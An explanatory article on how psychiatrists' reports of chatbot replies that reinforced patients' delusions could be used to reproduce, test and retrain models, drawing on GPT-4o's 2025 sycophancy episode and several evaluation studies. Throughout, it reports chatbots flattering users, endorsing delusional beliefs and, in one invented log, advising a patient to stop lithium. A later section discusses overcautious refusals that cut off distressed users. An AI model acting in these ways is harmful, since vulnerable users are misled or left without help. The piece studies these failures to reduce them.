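The scores are called reward signals, and the weight the company gives to each one matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks whether the repeated number plates he keeps seeing are a message to him. In this invented example, two possible replies get marks out of 10:

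| Reply | Safety and accuracy | User rating | Total if safety counts for 80% | Total if safety counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only he can see the pattern | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| It is probably a coincidence, and has he been sleeping? | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

Changing the weight on safety from the heavier value to the lighter one makes training favour the flattering reply instead of the sensible one, although nobody intended to build a model that flatters.

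OpenAI thinks something similar happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change looked useful on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model's replies validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

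OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later called the launch a mistake and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

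A thumbs-up records what a user thought of a reply just after reading it. The invented patient with the secret mission would probably have given one to the message about number plates. His psychiatrist reported that he was in hospital three weeks later, which no user rating could have shown.

### Six uses for one report

A developer could use the same clinical report in several ways, and each depends on different fields.

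| Use | What the developer does | Fields it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the failure | Runs the conversation again | Date, product, conversation identifier, memory and custom instructions |
| Writing a test case | Turns the exchange into a test for later models | The exchange, the messages before it, and why the clinician thinks it did harm |
| Refining the written standard | Clarifies what a good reply would be | Symptoms, other possible causes, outcome, and the clinician's idea of a better reply |
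| Training a detector | Teaches software to recognise risky conversations | Full log, with dates of heavy use and first symptom |
| Training the model | Pairs the harmful reply with a better one | Exact exchange, and a preferred reply from a clinician |
| Changing the product | Adjusts memory, session length or reminders | Hours and nights of use, account settings, and whether the belief carried over between conversations |

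The short form proposed earlier has no space to describe a better reply, so that should be a follow-up question. A developer doesn't need to quote the patient to refine the standard or change the product, so it could start on both before the patient has agreed to any use of his words in testing or training.

Reports describe only conversations that seem to have gone badly, so a developer who uses them to train or test a detector must add many harmless conversations, including some that look alarming, such as a novelist's plot about coded messages. Szoke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a detector on 100 therapy conversations that clinicians had written for the purpose. It was more than 90% accurate in all eight categories of risk, which did not include delusions, but its sensitivity, the share of real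 problems it found, ranged from 55% to 100%. Accuracy can be high even when sensitivity is low. If 11 of 100 conversations contain a dangerous reply, and the detector finds 6 of them with no false alarms, it is 95% accurate but has missed nearly half of the dangerous conversations.

A detector can also guide the chatbot's replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which the chatbot adapted its replies to a running score of the user's delusional language, and the language escalated much less.

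Product changes can be quick and fairly blunt. In 2023, for example, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to drift from the intended tone. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long to use it. The feature covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not necessarily have helped the patient with the secret mission.

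### One report from the ward to a new model

On May 9 the invented patient asked Chatbot X whether repeated number plates could be a message, and the chatbot replied that only he could see the pattern. By July he was well and had agreed to let the companies investigate the exchange, test models with it and use it in training. The operator found the conversation and confirmed that the quotation was genuine.

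The developer then rebuilds the conditions of that night, with the same model version, system prompt, stored memories and earlier messages, and generates the reply 200 times. The model endorses the belief in 30 of the 200 replies (15%). Without the stored memories, it does so in 4 of 200 (2%). An engineer who left out the memories and generated only 20 replies would have had a two-in-three chance of never seeing the model endorse the belief.

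A developer that can't reproduce a reported reply shouldn't assume that it was a fluke, because the test may not match the original conditions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used excerpts from the conversations of 18 of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to a user's message, and a second model judged its next reply. Delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 86% of the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, the figure was 50%. Some of this fall was inevitable because they had chosen the excerpts for their harmful replies. But the reruns also lacked the original system prompts and memories, and perhaps used a different version of the model.

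*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found large differences between its behaviour in the ordinary chat app and its behaviour through the programmers' interface, which most automated tests use. Chatbot X's developer should therefore test the phone app, because that is what the patient used.

Next, the developer's testers write 300 conversations based on this one. They replace the number plates with song lyrics or the time on a clock, and the mission with a divine message or a plot by neighbours. They vary how long the user has been talking and how certain he is. They also write harmless conversations in which someone jokes about seeing her birthday on a number plate, or is exhausted but has no strange beliefs.

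*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to turn case reports into tests. The researchers had a language model recombine details from 40 case reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced into 30 fictional people, none traceable to a real patient. Each fictional person had matched conversations, some with a delusion and some with the same distress but no delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. Comparing the matched conversations showed that the weaker models recognised distress about equally well in both but offered help far less often when the user was deluded.

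The patient's exchange also exposes a gap in the developer's written standard, which forbids "affirming delusional beliefs". He had only asked a question, so a grader could decide that there was no belief to affirm. A panel of clinicians proposes a more specific rule:

> If a user asks whether an ordinary coincidence has a special meaning for them, do not say or hint that it does. Acknowledge how it feels and offer the ordinary explanation. If they also mention sleeping very little or stopping medication, ask about that and encourage them to contact someone they trust.

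Aquilina and colleagues found some support for being this specific. When they had the models assess the user's distress before replying, the models confirmed delusions just as often. Having them assess whether the user was deluded, and then giving them guidance on how to respond, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

For training, clinicians write better replies to 200 of the test conversations. The developer pairs each reply with a harmful one and trains the model to prefer the clinician's. It leaves out the patient's words, because a model can memorise an unusual sentence and later repeat it to a stranger. Before release, staff can also give the model the first half of each of the patient's most distinctive sentences and check that it doesn't complete them. For DelusionEval, software removed identifying details and eight people then checked the excerpts by hand. This was manageable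 for excerpts of up to 20 messages, but the researchers judged it infeasible for longer ones and did not release them. Unfortunately, a developer may need a long conversation to reproduce the harm.

The remaining 100 conversations are for checking the result. They include themes that the model did not meet in training, and the harmless conversations.

| What the developer measures | Before | First retraining | Second retraining |
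|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the belief in the patient's conversation | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Endorses the belief in conversations like those used in training | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| Endorses the belief when the theme is new | 14% | 11% | 4% |
| Suggests mental health care in harmless conversations | 1% | 9% | 2% |

The first retraining mostly taught the model about number plates and similar signs. It barely helped with new themes, and the model began suggesting psychiatric help to people who were joking. For the second attempt, the developer adds more themes and more examples of harmless conversations. The developer also needs a new set of unseen conversations, because it used the results from the first set to decide what to change. The 0% in the top row is based on 200 replies, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

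Real models can show similarly surprising differences between tests. The post *AI Induced Psychosis* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well with the post's simulated users but poorly on another test with a different kind of character. Fixed tests also become less useful once developers train on them, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns. DelusionEval's shorter excerpts are public, so future models may be trained on them. A reporting centre could keep some cases private to avoid this problem.

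In September the psychiatrist receives a reply through the centre:

> We confirmed the exchange of May 9. When we repeated it with the patient's saved memories, the model endorsed the belief 15% of the time. The version released this week never endorsed it in 200 attempts, but it still endorsed 4% of similar beliefs in new test conversations. We cannot tell whether the exchange contributed to his illness. The log also contains advice to stop lithium, which we dealt with separately in June. The centre has 11 similar cases.

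Such a reply would show her what the report achieved and what to watch for in other patients.

### What OpenAI did with its clinicians

The closest real example is work that OpenAI described in October 2025. The company defined the kinds of harm, measured them, had outside experts review its definitions, changed the model and product, and measured again. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, much like the standard in the invented case. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the models' replies, or gave general advice.

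| Topic | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to experts | Automated test score, old and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the experts judged deliberately difficult conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other figures compare it with the GPT-5 of that August. Still, the experts' figures are probably the most useful, because the experts read the replies themselves. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If they had rejected half of the replies, the kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only about 0.4 to 0.5. A developer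 that trained a model on one clinician's opinion would therefore partly be training it on that clinician's personal preferences.

OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in method can change the estimates a lot. All of the figures measure how well replies followed the company's own standard, not whether fewer users became ill.

Later models do better on OpenAI's tests, though not steadily. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about mental health rose from 82% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 100% for the next two models and 99.9% for GPT-5.5 Instant. For self-harm, the share rose from 84% to 98%, then fell to 92% and 91%. A test on which models score 100% can't show further progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that these tests measure only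 whether a reply broke the company's policy, when they should measure whether it helped or harmed the user.

Outside researchers have found that models have improved, but unevenly. In DelusionEval, delusional behaviours appeared in 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, about 50% of GPT-4o's and 16% of GPT-5.4's. Larger models were not always safer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro showed these behaviours more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (64% against 56%). The model that judged the replies agreed only moderately with human raters (kappa of 0.57), so small differences mean little.

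These tests came out before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in handling conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the danger.

### One message or a whole conversation

The best-known clinical test of ChatGPT, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), used single messages. Amandeep Jutla and colleagues wrote 79 messages that expressed psychotic symptoms, such as grandiose ideas or hallucinations, and matched each with a control message of similar length and structure but without the symptom. They sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had written each reply rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

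With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate reply were 26 times higher for psychotic messages than for control messages. News coverage described this as "26 times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 5% of the control replies had been inappropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58% of the replies to psychotic messages were inappropriate, roughly 12 times the control rate. When the researchers analysed each version separately, the odds ratio was 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and GPT-5 overlap widely, and Jutla told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, that the team saw no difference between them.

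The test's matched control messages show that the symptoms made the replies worse, and the test can reveal failures on the first message, without a long conversation. But the researchers ran it on August 28 and 29, 2025, before OpenAI's October update, so the results described older models by the time they were published.

Testing single messages also misses harm that builds up over a conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares judging only the last reply to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who are already jaundiced. The article recommends scoring every reply in a long conversation to find when the chatbot first agrees with a strange idea and whether it later corrects itself. It adds that a transcript can't show a person's state of mind, so researchers should also measure people's certainty after they talk to the chatbot and their sleep that night.

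*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how earlier conversation affects the safety of a model's replies. One researcher played Lee, a depressed man who gradually became convinced that the world was a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none, part or all of that conversation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become more dangerous with more history. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective, because the history gave them more evidence that something was wrong. Testing only single messages would have made the first three models look too safe and missed the improvement in the other two.

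Two newer models handled Lee well, but it would be unwise to assume from this that newer models are safe in long conversations. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it was given more of the real conversations, by about 4 percentage points for every 100 extra messages. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30% to 41%. Lee's conversation was also a single, very obvious case, and real conversations may contain subtler signs scattered among ordinary questions.

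A developer could run single-message tests on every new version, since they take little compute, and then use a smaller set of long conversations, based on clinical reports, to decide whether to release it.

### Too few cases and too much caution

Training on a small number of reports can skew a model towards the kinds of cases that get reported. Suppose a centre sends a developer 40 cases, and 30 of them involve men with grandiose delusions because those patients are the ones who reach psychiatrists. Training on the 40 might make the model better at responding to a man who believes he has a secret mission, but no better at responding to a woman who has stopped eating. DelusionEval has the same weakness, as its 18 participants came largely from a support group and from cases in the news. The developer should use reports to decide which problems to look for, then write training examples for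 a much wider range of people. It could also compare the mix of reported cases with the mix found by searching hospital records.

Developers could also overcorrect, making the chatbot so cautious that it fails people who need to talk. Suppose a million users tell a chatbot that they feel hopeless, and 1,000 of them are in immediate danger. A rule to give a helpline number and end the conversation would cut off the other 999,000. Szoke and colleagues warn that strict filters can stop a depressed person from exploring their thoughts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites evidence from psychotherapy, where patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and from crisis lines, where callers often improve during the call. This evidence is suggestive at best, since patients may leave therapy because they are already getting worse, and the article acknowledges that it doesn't prove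 any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who slowly became psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 described his experiences in clinical terms on day 3, when they were still mild, and advised him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never recognised that he was ill. GPT-5.1 Instant eventually did, but it kept offering its own support and never suggested he take a break from the chatbot.

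The script was fixed, so the simulated user kept writing no matter what the chatbot replied. A real person might have taken Claude Haiku's advice on day 3 and called a doctor, or felt insulted and opened a different app. Claude Opus 4.5 was warm while advising the user to step away, which suggests a model can do both, although the raters often disagreed about how supportive replies were. In the test with Lee, the safer models also sometimes took responsibility for their earlier mistakes so that their change of tone would not seem like a betrayal.

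Developers can measure overcorrection by including harmless conversations and conversations with mildly distressed users in every test, as in the invented case. OpenAI does something similar and reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats.

### Whether clinicians' reports have changed a chatbot

No developer seems to have published a case in which a clinician's report of patient harm led to a change in a deployed model. Companies may have acted on such reports privately, but outsiders cannot check.

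OpenAI's work in 2025 is good evidence that clinicians recruited as advisers can influence a company's model. But those clinicians reviewed conversations and replies that the company gave them, and did not report on patients they had treated. OpenAI also builds many of its tests from difficult conversations in its own traffic, which show what users typed but not whether they later went to a hospital. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after monitoring early use and user feedback for two days.

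A developer could supply the missing evidence by publishing a few cases, with the patients' agreement. Each case would need to include the date of the report, the change the developer made, and the results on unseen conversations before and after that change.
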